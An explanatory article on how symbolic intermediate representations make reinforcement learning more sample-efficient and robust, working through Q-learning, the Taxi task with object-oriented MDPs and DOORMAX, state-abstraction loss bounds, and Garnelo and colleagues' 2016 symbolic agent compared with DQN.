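# Why and when intermediate symbolic representations make reinforcement learning more efficient and robust

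## What an intermediate symbolic representation is

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Many RL agents act directly on raw input, such as the pixels of a video game or the picture from a robot's camera. Others first turn that input into a symbolic representation, which describes the situation as discrete objects with types, attributes and relations, or as rules about them. The representation is intermediate when one part of the agent computes it from the raw input and another part uses it to plan or act. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) proposed building agents this way in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*. Their proposal is part of neurosymbolic AI, a wider field that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic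 AI* (2026) lists the current surveys of that field.

### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step, an RL agent receives the current state, a description of the situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. The agent's rule for picking an action in a given state is its policy. A chess agent might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move, so most of its moves bring no immediate feedback. It has to maximise the sum of rewards over the whole game, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay.

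Many methods handle the delay by estimating a value for each choice. Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. With the correct Q values in hand, acting well is easy: look up the current state and take the action with the highest number. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from experience. After each step, in which the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, it applies this update:

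$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The step size η sets how much of this difference the update removes.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a small case. Three cells stand in a column, S1 at the top and S3 at the bottom, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for stepping down out of S3, which ends the run. All Q values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and η is 1. In its first run the agent happens to step down from S3, so Q(S3, down) becomes 1. In the second run it steps down from S2 into S3. That step earns nothing, but the best action in S3 now has the value 1, and the update gives

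$$Q(S2,\text{down}) \leftarrow 0 + 1 \times [\,0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0\,] = 0.9$$

If η were 0.5, the new value would be 0.45. In the third run, Q(S1, down) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and from then on the agent can find its way from any of the three cells.

It took three runs for information about the reward to spread up three cells. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the correct values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so the experience it needs grows with the number of states. That number depends on how the designer describes the situation, and symbols are one way to describe it.

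When the states are images, a table with one row per state becomes hopeless, and a neural network takes its place. Researchers call the result deep RL. Three deep RL methods serve again and again as baselines for symbolic agents:

- DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate Q values from the screen image, and trains it on a store of past experience.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic, 2016) runs several copies of the agent in parallel and trains a policy, the actor, alongside an estimate of how good each situation is, the critic.
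- PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017) also trains a policy with the help of a value estimate, and limits how far any one update can move the policy.

### One frame, three descriptions

Take a toy version of a paddle game, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch a falling ball. The screen is eight pixels wide and six high. As pixels, one frame looks like this, with 1 for a lit pixel and 0 for a dark one:

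```
00000000
00100000
00000000
00000000
00000000
00000110
```

As a list of objects, counting columns from the left and rows from the top, the same frame reads:

| Object | Type | Column | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ball | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | paddle | 6–7 | 6 |

The scene can be described with just two relations: the ball is left of the paddle, and the ball is above the paddle. An agent is object-centric if it receives the list of objects instead of the undivided image.

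The agent has less to learn because of the relations between objects, not because the object list is shorter than the image. Forty-eight black-or-white pixels allow about 281 trillion different images, but the game produces only 280 of them, since the ball can be in 40 positions above the paddle's row and the paddle in 7. A table over images and a table over object lists would therefore each need 280 rows. If the agent notes only whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, to the right or straight above, the table needs 3 rows, and with three actions (left, right, stay) the agent has 9 values to learn instead of 840. Whatever it learns with the ball in one position on the left then applies to every position on the left.

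The object list helps in a different way. It names the things that matter, so the next stage can ignore the rest or compute relations from the list. Brightening the background slightly changes 45 of the 48 pixel values but leaves the list unchanged, as long as the program that writes the list still finds the ball and the paddle. A neural network trained on images may well learn to ignore the background and treat similar frames alike, but only through experience. Garnelo and colleagues describe this as gradually building up a statistical picture of the possible states.

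### From perception to a decision

An agent with an intermediate symbolic representation works in two stages. A neural network or a hand-written detector first turns the raw image into symbols, such as the object list above. A second component then uses the symbols to choose the action. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls this arrangement "learning for reasoning" and describes it as serial, since a reasoning module works on the symbols after the network extracts them. The survey distinguishes it from designs in which symbolic knowledge guides the training of a network and designs in which the network and the reasoning module pass results back and forth.

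The second component can be a policy, which is a learned mapping from symbols to actions, or a planner. A planner tries out sequences of actions on a world model (a learned or hand-written prediction of what each action will do) and picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome. The choice matters in the toy frame. Suppose the ball moves one column right and one row down at every step, and the paddle can move one column per step. A planner that has the object list and this rule of motion computes that the ball will reach the bottom row in column 7, where the paddle already is, and keeps the paddle still. A policy that has only the relation "ball left of paddle" moves left for two steps, stops when the ball is overhead, turns back too late and misses by one column.

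Three rows were too few because the relations left out the ball's direction of travel. A single frame can't show direction either, so pixel agents usually take the last few frames together as one input. A symbolic description reduces the experience an agent needs by leaving things out, and a person or a learning process has to decide which things.

Work in this area uses the layer of symbols to represent four kinds of content. The first is the state, as in the object list. The second is the rules of the world, such as "a ball that hits a wall bounces back", which a planner can use to predict what happens next. The third is progress on a task. A locked door looks the same in a camera image whether or not the robot has already fetched the key, so an agent that sees only the current image cannot tell which part of the task remains. A note such as "has key, door still locked" supplies the missing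 fact. The fourth is space, as in a map on which the robot marks where it saw the sofa and which areas it has yet to visit.

### The symbol grounding problem

Symbols have to be reliably connected to raw data, so that "ball" refers to the actual ball. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. In classical AI, programmers wrote the symbols by hand, and Garnelo and colleagues remark that the meaning of such symbols is "parasitic on meanings in the heads of their designers". They add that hand-made symbols miss much of the variety in real perceptual data and cannot adapt to an unfamiliar environment. They propose having a neural network learn the symbols instead. Grounding errors are especially harmful in a pipeline because the policy never receives the image and so cannot detect them. If the detector mistakes a speck of dirt for the ball, the policy responds to the speck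 as if it were the ball. Researchers are still working on the problem. *GRAIL* (2026) concerns agents that ground their concepts autonomously, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) is an introduction to "reasoning shortcuts", in which a system reaches correct answers through symbols attached to the wrong things.

### How researchers measure the gain

Sample efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given performance. Researchers either count the steps an agent takes to reach a target score, or fix the number of steps and compare final scores. The Atari 100K benchmark does the latter, allowing 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. With either method, counting only the agent's own steps leaves out any data used beforehand, such as thousands of labelled images used to train a detector.

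Robustness is how much of its performance an agent keeps when the situation differs from training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), for example, reports how scores change between original Atari games and modified versions of them. An agent that scores 1.0 in the original game and 0.4 in the modified one has kept 40% of its performance. How bad that is depends on whether the modification also made the game harder for everyone else. A test of zero-shot transfer allows no further training on the changed task, because even a little retraining would make it a test of how fast the agent adapts.

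Raw scores do not compare across games, since one game hands out points by the thousand and another by the handful. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score,

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{A - R}{|H - R|}$$

where A is the agent's average score, R the score of random play and H that of a human reference player. If random play earns 2 points, the human 30 and the agent 16, the agent's score is 14/28 = 0.5. Zero means no better than random, and anything above 1 beats the reference player. Who that player is varies in the telling. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) equates a score of 1 with average human performance, whereas the 2025 paper on modified games notes that its reference scores come from professional game testers and calls its measure an expert score.

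An average over many games can still mislead. Suppose eight training runs end with human-normalised scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1.1 and 12. Their mean is 1.85, well above the human score of 1, although six of the eight runs scored below the human. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest, here 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, for a score of 0.4. Outliers like the 12 occur in practice. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as Atari games that RL agents master easily and that inflate the mean. The IQM became common after Agarwal and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), criticised the field for comparing means and medians while ignoring the uncertainty that comes from a small number of training runs. *Reframing Object-Centric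 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents of the object-list kind, follows their advice and reports the IQM with 95% confidence intervals. The IQM can hide complete failures in a few games, because those results may fall in the discarded lowest quarter. Some papers therefore also plot the share of runs that exceed each score.

### The claim

Garnelo and colleagues criticise deep RL for learning slowly, because it needs very large amounts of training data, and for being brittle, in that a network trained on one task often does very poorly on another that is almost the same. They argue that symbols address both problems. An agent that learns about kinds of objects and their relations should need less experience, because what it learns applies to many situations. It should also fail less often, because changes in colour or layout that don't affect the objects and their relations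 shouldn't affect its decisions. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023) lists improved efficiency and robustness among the general benefits of combining neural and symbolic methods.

Yu and colleagues probably use "robustness" to mean tolerance of messy input. They list weak robustness as a disadvantage of symbolic systems and strong robustness as an advantage of neural ones, which seems to contradict the claim that symbols make reinforcement learning more robust. But they also credit symbolic systems with strong generalisation and fault them for handling unstructured data badly. The definition above concerns any departure from training, so it covers both generalisation and tolerance of messy input, and a system can have one without the other. For example, the symbols may carry over perfectly to a new layout while the detector that produces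 them fails under new lighting. Efficient learning doesn't guarantee robustness either. An agent may learn quickly from its symbols and still fail when the game changes, if the symbols record something that held only in training, such as the exact column in which a wall stood.

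## A taxi on a grid: how describing objects cuts the experience needed

The Taxi task, which Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2000, is small enough that every possible situation can be counted, so it shows clearly how a symbolic description reduces the experience an agent needs. A taxi drives around a five-by-five grid with walls between some of the cells. It has to pick up a passenger from one of four marked cells and drop them off at whichever marked cell is their destination. Its six actions are north, south, east, west, pick up and drop off. In the usual scoring, the taxi loses 1 point for every step, gains 20 for a delivery, and loses 10 for a pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place.

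The taxi can be in 25 cells, the passenger in five places (the four marked cells or the taxi itself), and there are four possible destinations. That makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states and, with six actions, 3,000 state-action pairs. If an agent numbers the states from 1 to 500, it has to try every pair at least once. Even after it learns that it can drive north from some cell while the passenger waits in one corner, it has to test the same move again for when the passenger waits in another. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, described the task in a way that let the agent skip most of this repetition.

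### Taxi as a set of objects

Researchers usually formalise an RL task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, rewards and a discount factor. Diuk and colleagues' object-oriented MDP (OO-MDP) keeps this framework but represents each state as a collection of objects. Each object belongs to a class, which determines what attributes it has.

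| Class | Attributes | Objects on the 5 × 5 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | x, y | 1 |
| Passenger | x, y, in-taxi (true or false) | 1 |
| Destination | x, y | 1 |
| Wall | position | 26 |

Relations are yes-or-no functions of two objects, and Taxi needs five of them. The relation touchN(taxi, wall) is true if there is a wall directly north of the taxi, touchS, touchE and touchW do the same for the other directions, and on(taxi, passenger) is true if the two share a cell. An effect is a change to one attribute. A rule combines an action, a condition and an effect. For example, if touchN(taxi, wall) is false, driving north adds 1 to the taxi's y.

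The designer defines relations for classes of objects, not for individual objects, so a single rule about walls covers all 25 cells and any wall added later. An agent that only numbers its states has to learn the effect of each wall separately, in each cell it borders.

### How DOORMAX learns the rules

The learning algorithm, DOORMAX (Deterministic Object-Oriented Rmax), starts without any rules and learns them by observing what its actions change. It turns each state into a string of seven digits, each showing whether a fact that might matter is true (1) or false (0). Four digits record whether there is a wall to the north, south, east and west of the taxi. The other three record whether the taxi is on the passenger, whether it is on the destination, and whether the passenger is in the taxi.

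Suppose the taxi is at column 2, row 4, with the passenger aboard and walls to its north and west. The string is 1001001. The agent drives east and arrives at column 3. Two effects would explain the change, "add 1 to x" and "set x to 3", and DOORMAX keeps both. There is no wall to the west of the new cell, so the string is now 1000001. The agent drives east again and arrives at column 4, which fits "add 1 to x" or "set x to 4". The two "set" explanations contradict each other, while "add 1" has held both times. DOORMAX therefore merges the two strings under which it saw "add 1", keeping the characters that agree and putting a star where they differ:

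$$1001001 \oplus 1000001 = 100{*}001$$

The agent has learned that driving east adds 1 to x whether or not there is a wall to the west. The rule is still too narrow, since it requires a wall to the north and a passenger in the taxi. If the agent next drives east on open floor with an empty taxi, the string is 0000000 and the merge gives \*00\*00\*. More eastward moves in other situations reduce the rule to \*\*0\*\*\*\*, which requires only that there be no wall to the east. The remaining 0 never becomes a star, because the taxi can never drive east through a wall.

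DOORMAX has a separate rule for actions that change nothing. If the taxi drives north into a wall, the algorithm stores the current string as a failure condition for that action and from then on predicts that north will do nothing in that situation. It does not merge failure conditions. An effect needs all of its requirements to hold, so a fact that differs between two successes can't be a requirement, but an action can fail because any one requirement is missing. Picking up fails if the passenger is somewhere else and also if the passenger is already aboard, and merging such cases could erase the facts that explain them. As a result, the agent learns about failures one string at a time.

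When neither a rule nor a failure condition fits, or when two rules contradict each other, DOORMAX predicts a move to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward forever. The agent then plans with the rules it has learned so far and heads for whatever it has not tried yet. This optimism comes from an older algorithm, Rmax. Taxi is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the agent needs to try each case only once.

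### Counting the observations

Diuk and colleagues proved how often DOORMAX can be caught without a prediction when an action changes something. Take one action, one attribute and one type of effect (adding, say, or setting). Let n be the number of characters in the string and k the largest number of different effects that the action can have on that attribute. The algorithm may meet an effect for the first time, which can happen k times. It may meet one effect more than k allows, in which case it discards that type of effect for good, and that happens once. Otherwise it has seen the effect before but under a string that doesn't fit the rule, and the merge then turns at least one character into a star. There are k rules with n characters each, so this can happen at most nk times. The total is

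$$nk + k + 1$$

In Taxi, n is 7, and k is 1 because driving east only adds 1 to x. That gives 7 + 1 + 1 = 9.

The 9 covers only one action, one attribute and one type of effect, so it can't be compared directly with the 3,000 state-action pairs. With two types of effect, the paper's bound for an action and attribute is 2 × 9 + 1 = 19. The extra 1 is for when the two types give different predictions and one is ruled out. Each of the six actions changes one attribute, so the whole task needs at most 6 × 19 = 114 informative surprises. A ten-by-ten grid with eight marked locations has 7,200 states and 43,200 state-action pairs, but the bound is still 114 because the formula doesn't include the size of the grid.

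The bound does not count actions that change nothing. Seven characters allow 2⁷ = 128 strings, so each action can fail in at most 128 distinguishable situations, whatever the size of the grid. But this number doubles with every fact the designer adds and passes a million at 20 facts. Diuk and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the agent meets exponentially many failures before it sees the effects it needs. Another algorithm they cite, SLF-Rmax, has a worst-case guarantee on the order of nᴹ, where M is the largest number of facts in any one condition. They expect DOORMAX to be much faster in many tasks and suggest running the two in parallel.

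### What the agents achieved

The paper's baseline is Factored-Rmax, which explores with the same optimism but describes a state as a list of variables. Diuk and colleagues gave this algorithm help too, in the form of a dynamic Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables influence which under each action) and ready-made features for whether the passenger was in the taxi and whether the taxi was at the destination. They ran each algorithm 100 times on each grid and counted the steps until its policy was optimal from six test positions.

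| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 500 | 7,200 | 14.4× |
| Steps, Factored-Rmax | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85× |
| Steps, DOORMAX | 529 | 821 | 1.55× |

DOORMAX needed about a third of the baseline's experience on the small grid and about a twenty-fourth on the large one. The diagram specifies that the taxi's new row depends on its old row, but Factored-Rmax still has to learn the result of driving north for each row. It has to learn the results of driving east and west for every cell, because walls make them depend on both row and column. DOORMAX's steps beyond the 114 surprises are probably failed actions and drives across the grid to reach something new, which would also explain why the larger grid takes somewhat longer.

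Describing objects reduces the experience needed, but not the computing time per step. On the large grid, the two algorithms took almost the same time per step, 294 milliseconds for DOORMAX and 307 for Factored-Rmax. DOORMAX's time per step grew 21-fold from the small grid to the large one.

An independent programmer reproduced the result. borea17 (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a public reimplementation, reports 502 steps on the small grid and 1,086 on the large one for DOORMAX, against 1,687 and 21,868 for the baseline. DOORMAX's experience more than doubled here instead of growing by half, but the gap to the baseline is about as large. The same page reprints a comparison on the small grid from Carlos Diuk's dissertation, with what each learner knew in advance:

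| Learner | Prior knowledge | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | number of states and actions | 106,859 |
| Q-learning with optimistic starting values | the same, and the maximum reward | 29,350 |
| Rmax | the same, and the maximum reward | 4,151 |
| Factored-Rmax | maximum reward, diagram of influences | 1,676 |
| DOORMAX | maximum reward, objects, relations | 529 |
| People who don't play video games | the actions and a picture of the game | 101 |
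| People who play video games | the actions and a picture of the game | 48.8 |

Diuk Wasser's dissertation, *An object-oriented representation for efficient reinforcement learning*, claims "several orders of magnitude faster learning" on a large class of problems. On this grid, that is true only against plain Q-learning, which needed about 200 times as many steps as DOORMAX. Rmax achieves most of that speedup without objects. It uses the same 500 numbered states as Q-learning but learns 26 times faster, because it explores what it hasn't tried and plans with what it has learned. The objects and relations account for the remaining factor of about 8. Their share grows with the grid, because larger grids have more state-action pairs but the same number of rules.

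### Pitfall, and what people supplied by hand

Diuk and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial video game, Pitfall (1982), in which a man crosses a jungle. The agent had to cross the first screen from left to right in as few actions as possible. A modified Atari emulator identified objects by clusters of colour and sent their positions to DOORMAX, which had seven actions to choose from. After 494 actions, or 4,810 frames, DOORMAX had learned an optimal policy, which crosses the screen in 94 actions. It learned, for example, that walking right does nothing when a wall is in the way, and that pressing up on a ladder adds 8 to the man's y-coordinate. The experiment shows that the method can work from a real game's images, but it covers only one screen with one fixed starting position, and without a baseline it doesn't show how much experience the object representation saved.

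In both tasks, the researchers chose the classes, attributes, relations and types of effect. For Pitfall, they also wrote the colour detector and added diagonal relations so that the rules could capture getting on and off ladders. In the dissertation's experiments, the agent was also given the reward function and learned only the effects of its actions. Hershkowitz (2015), in *Leveraging and Learning Propositional Functions for Large State Spaces*, a thesis at Brown University, found that DOORMAX often can't predict anything if the set of relations or effects is incomplete. The user also has to set k low enough for the algorithm to discard wrong explanations quickly, but not so low that it discards the right one. Hershkowitz adds that the pseudocode in the 2008 paper fails even on simple Taxi tasks and gives a corrected version, but is unsure whether the error was in the write-up or in the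 idea itself.

DOORMAX also assumes that actions are deterministic. If the taxi sometimes skids, driving east will sometimes leave it where it was, and DOORMAX will wrongly record the situation as one in which driving east fails. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) replaces the single effect of each condition with a probability distribution over several effects and tests a learning algorithm for this version on a five-by-five maze.

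### Learning the relations

The relations are the most demanding thing to supply by hand, since a designer has to know in advance that a wall next to the taxi matters. Hershkowitz showed that an agent can learn them. For every pair of classes, the program computes the smallest difference between their attributes, for example between the taxi's y and that of any wall. Each time the agent acts, the program stores these numbers under the action, labelled true if a given effect occurred and false if it didn't. A decision tree trained on these examples replaces the string and predicts from the numbers whether the effect will occur.

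Hershkowitz compared three agents on the five-by-five grid. Tabular Rmax took about 4,500 actions to settle on an optimal policy, DOORMAX with expert-written relations took about 260, and DOORMAX with learned relations took about 350. The set-up differs from the 2008 one, so these figures can be compared only with one another. On this task, DOORMAX seems to keep most of its advantage over Rmax without hand-written relations. The agent that learned its relations was still given the types of effect and a clean list of objects with exact coordinates, and its world was deterministic.

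The learned relations were less reliable in new layouts. Hershkowitz trained the trees on 10,000 observations from the standard map, then tested them on maps of random size with rearranged walls. The trees for walls to the east and west worked better there than those for walls to the north and south. The standard map has no horizontal walls except its outer edges, so Hershkowitz suspects that a tree could succeed in training by using the distance to a fixed marked cell to tell that the taxi was in the top row. When the observations came from many different maps, the north and south trees became almost perfect. A hand-written touchN avoids this problem because its author already knew to use the wall's position relative to the taxi.

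Later work learns more of the description. *Learning portable symbolic representations* (2021), a doctoral thesis from the University of the Witwatersrand, converts observations from environments such as video games into symbols about objects that a classical planner can use. It finds that an agent can reuse these symbols to learn later tasks from fewer observations. The learned schemas that researchers applied to Breakout also use rules that link conditions to effects.

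### What a merge can cost

Whether an agent can safely treat different situations as the same depends on what it uses the description for. DOORMAX uses its strings only to predict what an action will change, while the planner keeps working with the full coordinates. No policy could always choose the best action from the string alone. On open floor, with the passenger waiting somewhere else, the string is 0000000 wherever the taxi and the passenger are, but the best action is north in some of these situations and south in others.

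The theory of state abstraction sets out when a merge is harmless. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman gave the standard classification in 2006. Their strictest condition for merging states s₁ and s₂ is that for every action a and every group C of merged states,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in C} T(s'|s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} T(s'|s_2,a)$$

where R is the expected reward and T the probability of the next state. In words, the two states must pay the same and must lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. The best policy for the merged task is then also best for the original one. Taxi already contains a merge of this kind. Once the passenger is aboard, the description no longer records which corner they came from, and nothing that happens afterwards depends on it. The seven-character string fails the test, because driving east from one 0000000 cell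 brings the taxi up against a wall and from another leaves it on open floor.

Looser conditions also suffice. The merged states can have the same optimal Q value for every action, or merely share a best action and its value. Sharing only the best action is not enough. Suppose the agent should take the same action in two states, but receives a reward of 10 in one and nothing in the other. If it merges them and meets both equally often, it values the merged state at 5. Given an earlier choice between a certain 6 and a step into the state that leads to 10, it takes the 6 and gets 4 less than it could have, although it would have acted correctly in either of the merged states.

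Exact equality is rare, so the size of the loss from a near miss matters. David Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman published bounds for this in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2016). If merged states differ by at most ε in the optimal Q value of every action, the best policy for the merged task loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in total discounted reward, from any starting state. The argument is short. Averaging over merged states puts an error of up to ε into each Q value, and since every value also builds on the values of later states, the errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). An agent that relies on Q values with this error can overrate one action and underrate another, so it gives up at most twice the error in a single decision. Summing over all future decisions brings in a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

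For γ = 0.95 the bound is 800ε, so merging states whose values differ by 0.01 could lose as much as 8 points in a game where a delivery earns 20, though actual losses may be far smaller than this worst case. Checking any of these conditions is a bigger problem, because it requires the optimal values or the true transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't have before learning the task. In practice, designers merge states that differ only in ways they believe to be irrelevant. There is also some tension between making a merge safe and making it carry over to other tasks. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, build descriptions from task-independent predictions about the environment, and characterise the transfer these allow as optimal but limited.

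### More than one passenger

The strings in DOORMAX are propositional, meaning that each character states one fact and can't refer to a particular object. This works with one passenger, but with two, "the taxi is on a passenger" doesn't specify which passenger will be in the taxi after a pick-up. The problem is clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse. A push to the east works if nothing blocks the box. Suppose the string records that there is a box east of the worker and a wall east of a box. Both facts are true if the box next to the worker is against a wall, and also if that box is free and another box is against a wall. The string is the same in both cases, but the push fails in the first and works in the second.

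Giving each object its own name ("box 1", "box 2") removes the ambiguity, but the description again grows exponentially with the number of objects, as *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (2013) observes for the blocks world, a classic task of stacking blocks on a table. The description is also redundant, because the names are arbitrary and the agent has to relearn for block 2 whatever it learned about block 1. Relational reinforcement learning avoids the names by using variables. Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Kurt Driessens developed it around 2000 by combining Q-learning with inductive logic programming, a method for learning logical rules from examples. Their agents stored Q values in a decision tree with tests such as "there is a block A with nothing on top of it", so one branch applied to any block that met the condition. Diuk and colleagues chose a less expressive but simpler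 description that an agent can provably learn quickly.

Deictic descriptions, which pick out objects by their role, as in "the block I am looking at", are a compromise between the two. *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* gave agents such descriptions, and they didn't work very well. An agent that receives only facts about the block it is looking at can't tell apart states that differ only elsewhere. It could use its recent history to do so, but that history is informative only once the agent already behaves sensibly. The paper suggests learning a model that includes the hidden part of the state, or moving to fully relational descriptions.

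Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, brought deictic descriptions into OO-MDPs without hiding information from the agent when it plans. They define each condition relative to the object whose change the agent wants to predict, such as whether there is a wall to the east of this box. The method assumes that the agent has the full state, and it uses the deictic descriptions only to predict effects. Their version of DOORMAX keeps a provable bound on the experience it needs and covers tasks that the propositional version can't learn efficiently. In Taxi, the learned rules carried over to different numbers of passengers, and in Sokoban, rules learned on one grid carried over to a larger one without further training.

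In the reports published by NIPS (2018), the conference's reviewers disagreed about how much this achieves. One called the Sokoban transfer impressive but noted that the paper doesn't show how well an agent performs when it plans with the transferred rules. The same reviewer asked for tests under less ideal conditions, such as some uncertainty about the state of the world. Another considered the theory worthwhile but its practical significance low, because OO-MDPs need a lot of prior knowledge and fail badly in environments that don't match their built-in assumptions.

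## A collecting game: the 2016 proposal and its 2018 re-examination

DOORMAX was given its objects in Taxi, and in Pitfall it got them from a colour detector that the researchers had written. Garnelo and colleagues wanted a neural network to discover the objects without labels, and an RL algorithm to learn from them. Their 2016 prototype plays a simple game in which a figure on a board collects some shapes and avoids others. In *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018) built a simplified copy of the prototype. The copy played badly, and they fixed it with two small changes to how it learns and how it chooses its moves.

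### Four complaints and four principles

Besides criticizing deep RL for slow learning and brittleness, Garnelo and colleagues argue in the 2016 paper that its agents are purely reactive, going from input to action without planning or reasoning about causes. They also find the agents opaque, because it is hard to extract from a network the reasons for a particular move. To address all four problems, they propose the two-stage agent, in which a neural network supplies the symbols, and they base its design on four principles.

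Conceptual abstraction means recognising that a new situation resembles an old one. A person who has played Pong sees at once that Breakout also has a paddle and a ball, whereas DQN has to learn Breakout from scratch. Compositional structure means that symbols can combine and recombine without limit, as words do in sentences. Garnelo and colleagues suggest using probabilistic first-order logic for this, a language for making statements about objects and their relations and assigning probabilities to those statements. They argue that a fixed-length list of numbers could not represent its formulas, because formulas can be arbitrarily long.

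Common sense priors are assumptions that the designer builds in so that the agent doesn't have to learn them. For example, objects tend to persist, they usually move along continuous paths, and most of space is empty. Image-processing networks already contain one such assumption, that the same pattern can appear anywhere in the picture. Causal reasoning means discovering rules about what causes what, and using them to plan ahead or to recognize that two situations work the same way.

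The prototype follows these principles only partly. It contains no logic and no planner, and Garnelo and colleagues say that its symbolic part does very little high-level reasoning. Its results are therefore evidence about a few common sense priors and about describing objects by their relative positions, but they provide little evidence about logic or causal rules.

### From pixels to a table of values

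The player controls a plus sign that moves up, down, left or right. Touching a cross earns 1 point, touching a circle loses 1 point, and the touched object disappears.

To find the objects, Garnelo and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on 5,000 generated images with varying numbers of scattered shapes. For each pixel, the program takes the strongest response among the network's filters and keeps the pixel if that response exceeds a threshold, ideally leaving one pixel per object. It then compares the responses of all the filters at that pixel with those of the object types it has already stored. If the closest type is within a limit set by hand, the object gets that type. Otherwise, the program creates a new one. Types are identified by consistently assigned numbers, not by names such as "cross". This grounds the symbols in the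 images without labeled data, though only for three shapes on a plain background.

The second stage follows objects from frame to frame. For each object in one frame and each candidate in the next, the program computes how likely it is that the two are the same:

$$L = w_1\,\frac{1}{1+d} \;+\; w_2\,T_{ab} \;+\; w_3\,\frac{1}{1+\Delta N}$$

Here d is the distance between the two sightings, T_ab is the estimated probability that an object of type a turns into type b between frames, and ΔN is the change in the number of neighbours. The program learns the probabilities T from earlier frames, while the weights w are set by hand. Suppose the weights are all ⅓ and a plus sign could match either a plus sign one unit away with the same number of neighbours or a circle two units away with one more neighbour. If plus signs never turn into circles, the candidate plus sign scores (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.83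 and the circle scores (0.33 + 0 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.28. An extra type 0, "non-existent", covers objects that appear or vanish, so a collected cross becomes type 0.

In the third stage, the program replaces the objects' coordinates with their positions relative to one another and records how these change between frames. A cross two cells to the right of the player is then represented the same way anywhere on the board. The program records a pair of objects only if they lie within a certain distance of each other. Garnelo and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring distant objects can leave the agent with a policy that is only locally optimal, but accept this in return for much faster training. A controlled comparison from 2026 tests the value of relative positions separately.

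The agent keeps one table of Q values for each pair of object types, such as player and cross, and updates each table with ordinary Q-learning. A state in a table describes the two objects' relative position and motion. To choose a move, the agent looks up every pair of objects in range, adds their values for each of the four moves and takes the move with the largest sum. An observer can trace any decision back to the pairs that contributed most to it.

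The tables are small. If the radius reached two cells in every direction, an object could be in 24 positions relative to the player, so with four moves a table of positions would have 96 entries (tracking changes between frames adds some more). A single table for a whole board with eight crosses and eight circles would have to distinguish 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of remaining objects, before counting the player's position. Cobo, Isbell and Thomaz, in *Object Focused Q-learning for Autonomous Agents*, had already built an agent with one Q function per class of object. They calculated that with m objects that can each be in k states, Q-learning needs experience on the order of kᵐ log kᵐ for the whole board and k log k for a separate table. Their proof assumes that the objects are independent and that each gives its own reward.

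### What the 2016 agent achieved

The game had four variants, which differed in the objects on the board and in whether the layout changed between games. Garnelo and colleagues trained 20 agents on each variant for up to 1,000 epochs of 100 steps, and tested them on ten games after every tenth epoch. Besides the score, they measured the percentage of collected objects that were crosses, which is about 50% for random play. This percentage is meaningful only in variants with both crosses and circles, and they compared their agent with DQN on those variants.

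| Training | Test | DQN | Symbolic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles only, fixed grid | same | no comparison | score improved |
| Circles and crosses, fixed grid | same | 100% | about 70% |
| Circles only, random layout | same | no comparison | score improved |
| Circles and crosses, random layout | same | about 50% | about 70% |
| Circles and crosses, fixed grid | random layout | about 50% | about 70% |

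On the fixed grid, DQN soon found that moving diagonally downwards hits only crosses. That route is useless once the objects move, and DQN did no better than chance on random layouts, whether it had trained on them or on the grid. The symbolic agent needed about 200 epochs to learn an effective policy for the random game. Garnelo and colleagues suspect that DQN would have to see a very large number of games to learn the statistics of all the possible layouts. They think longer training might be enough, but predict that DQN would never master random layouts if it trained only on the grid.

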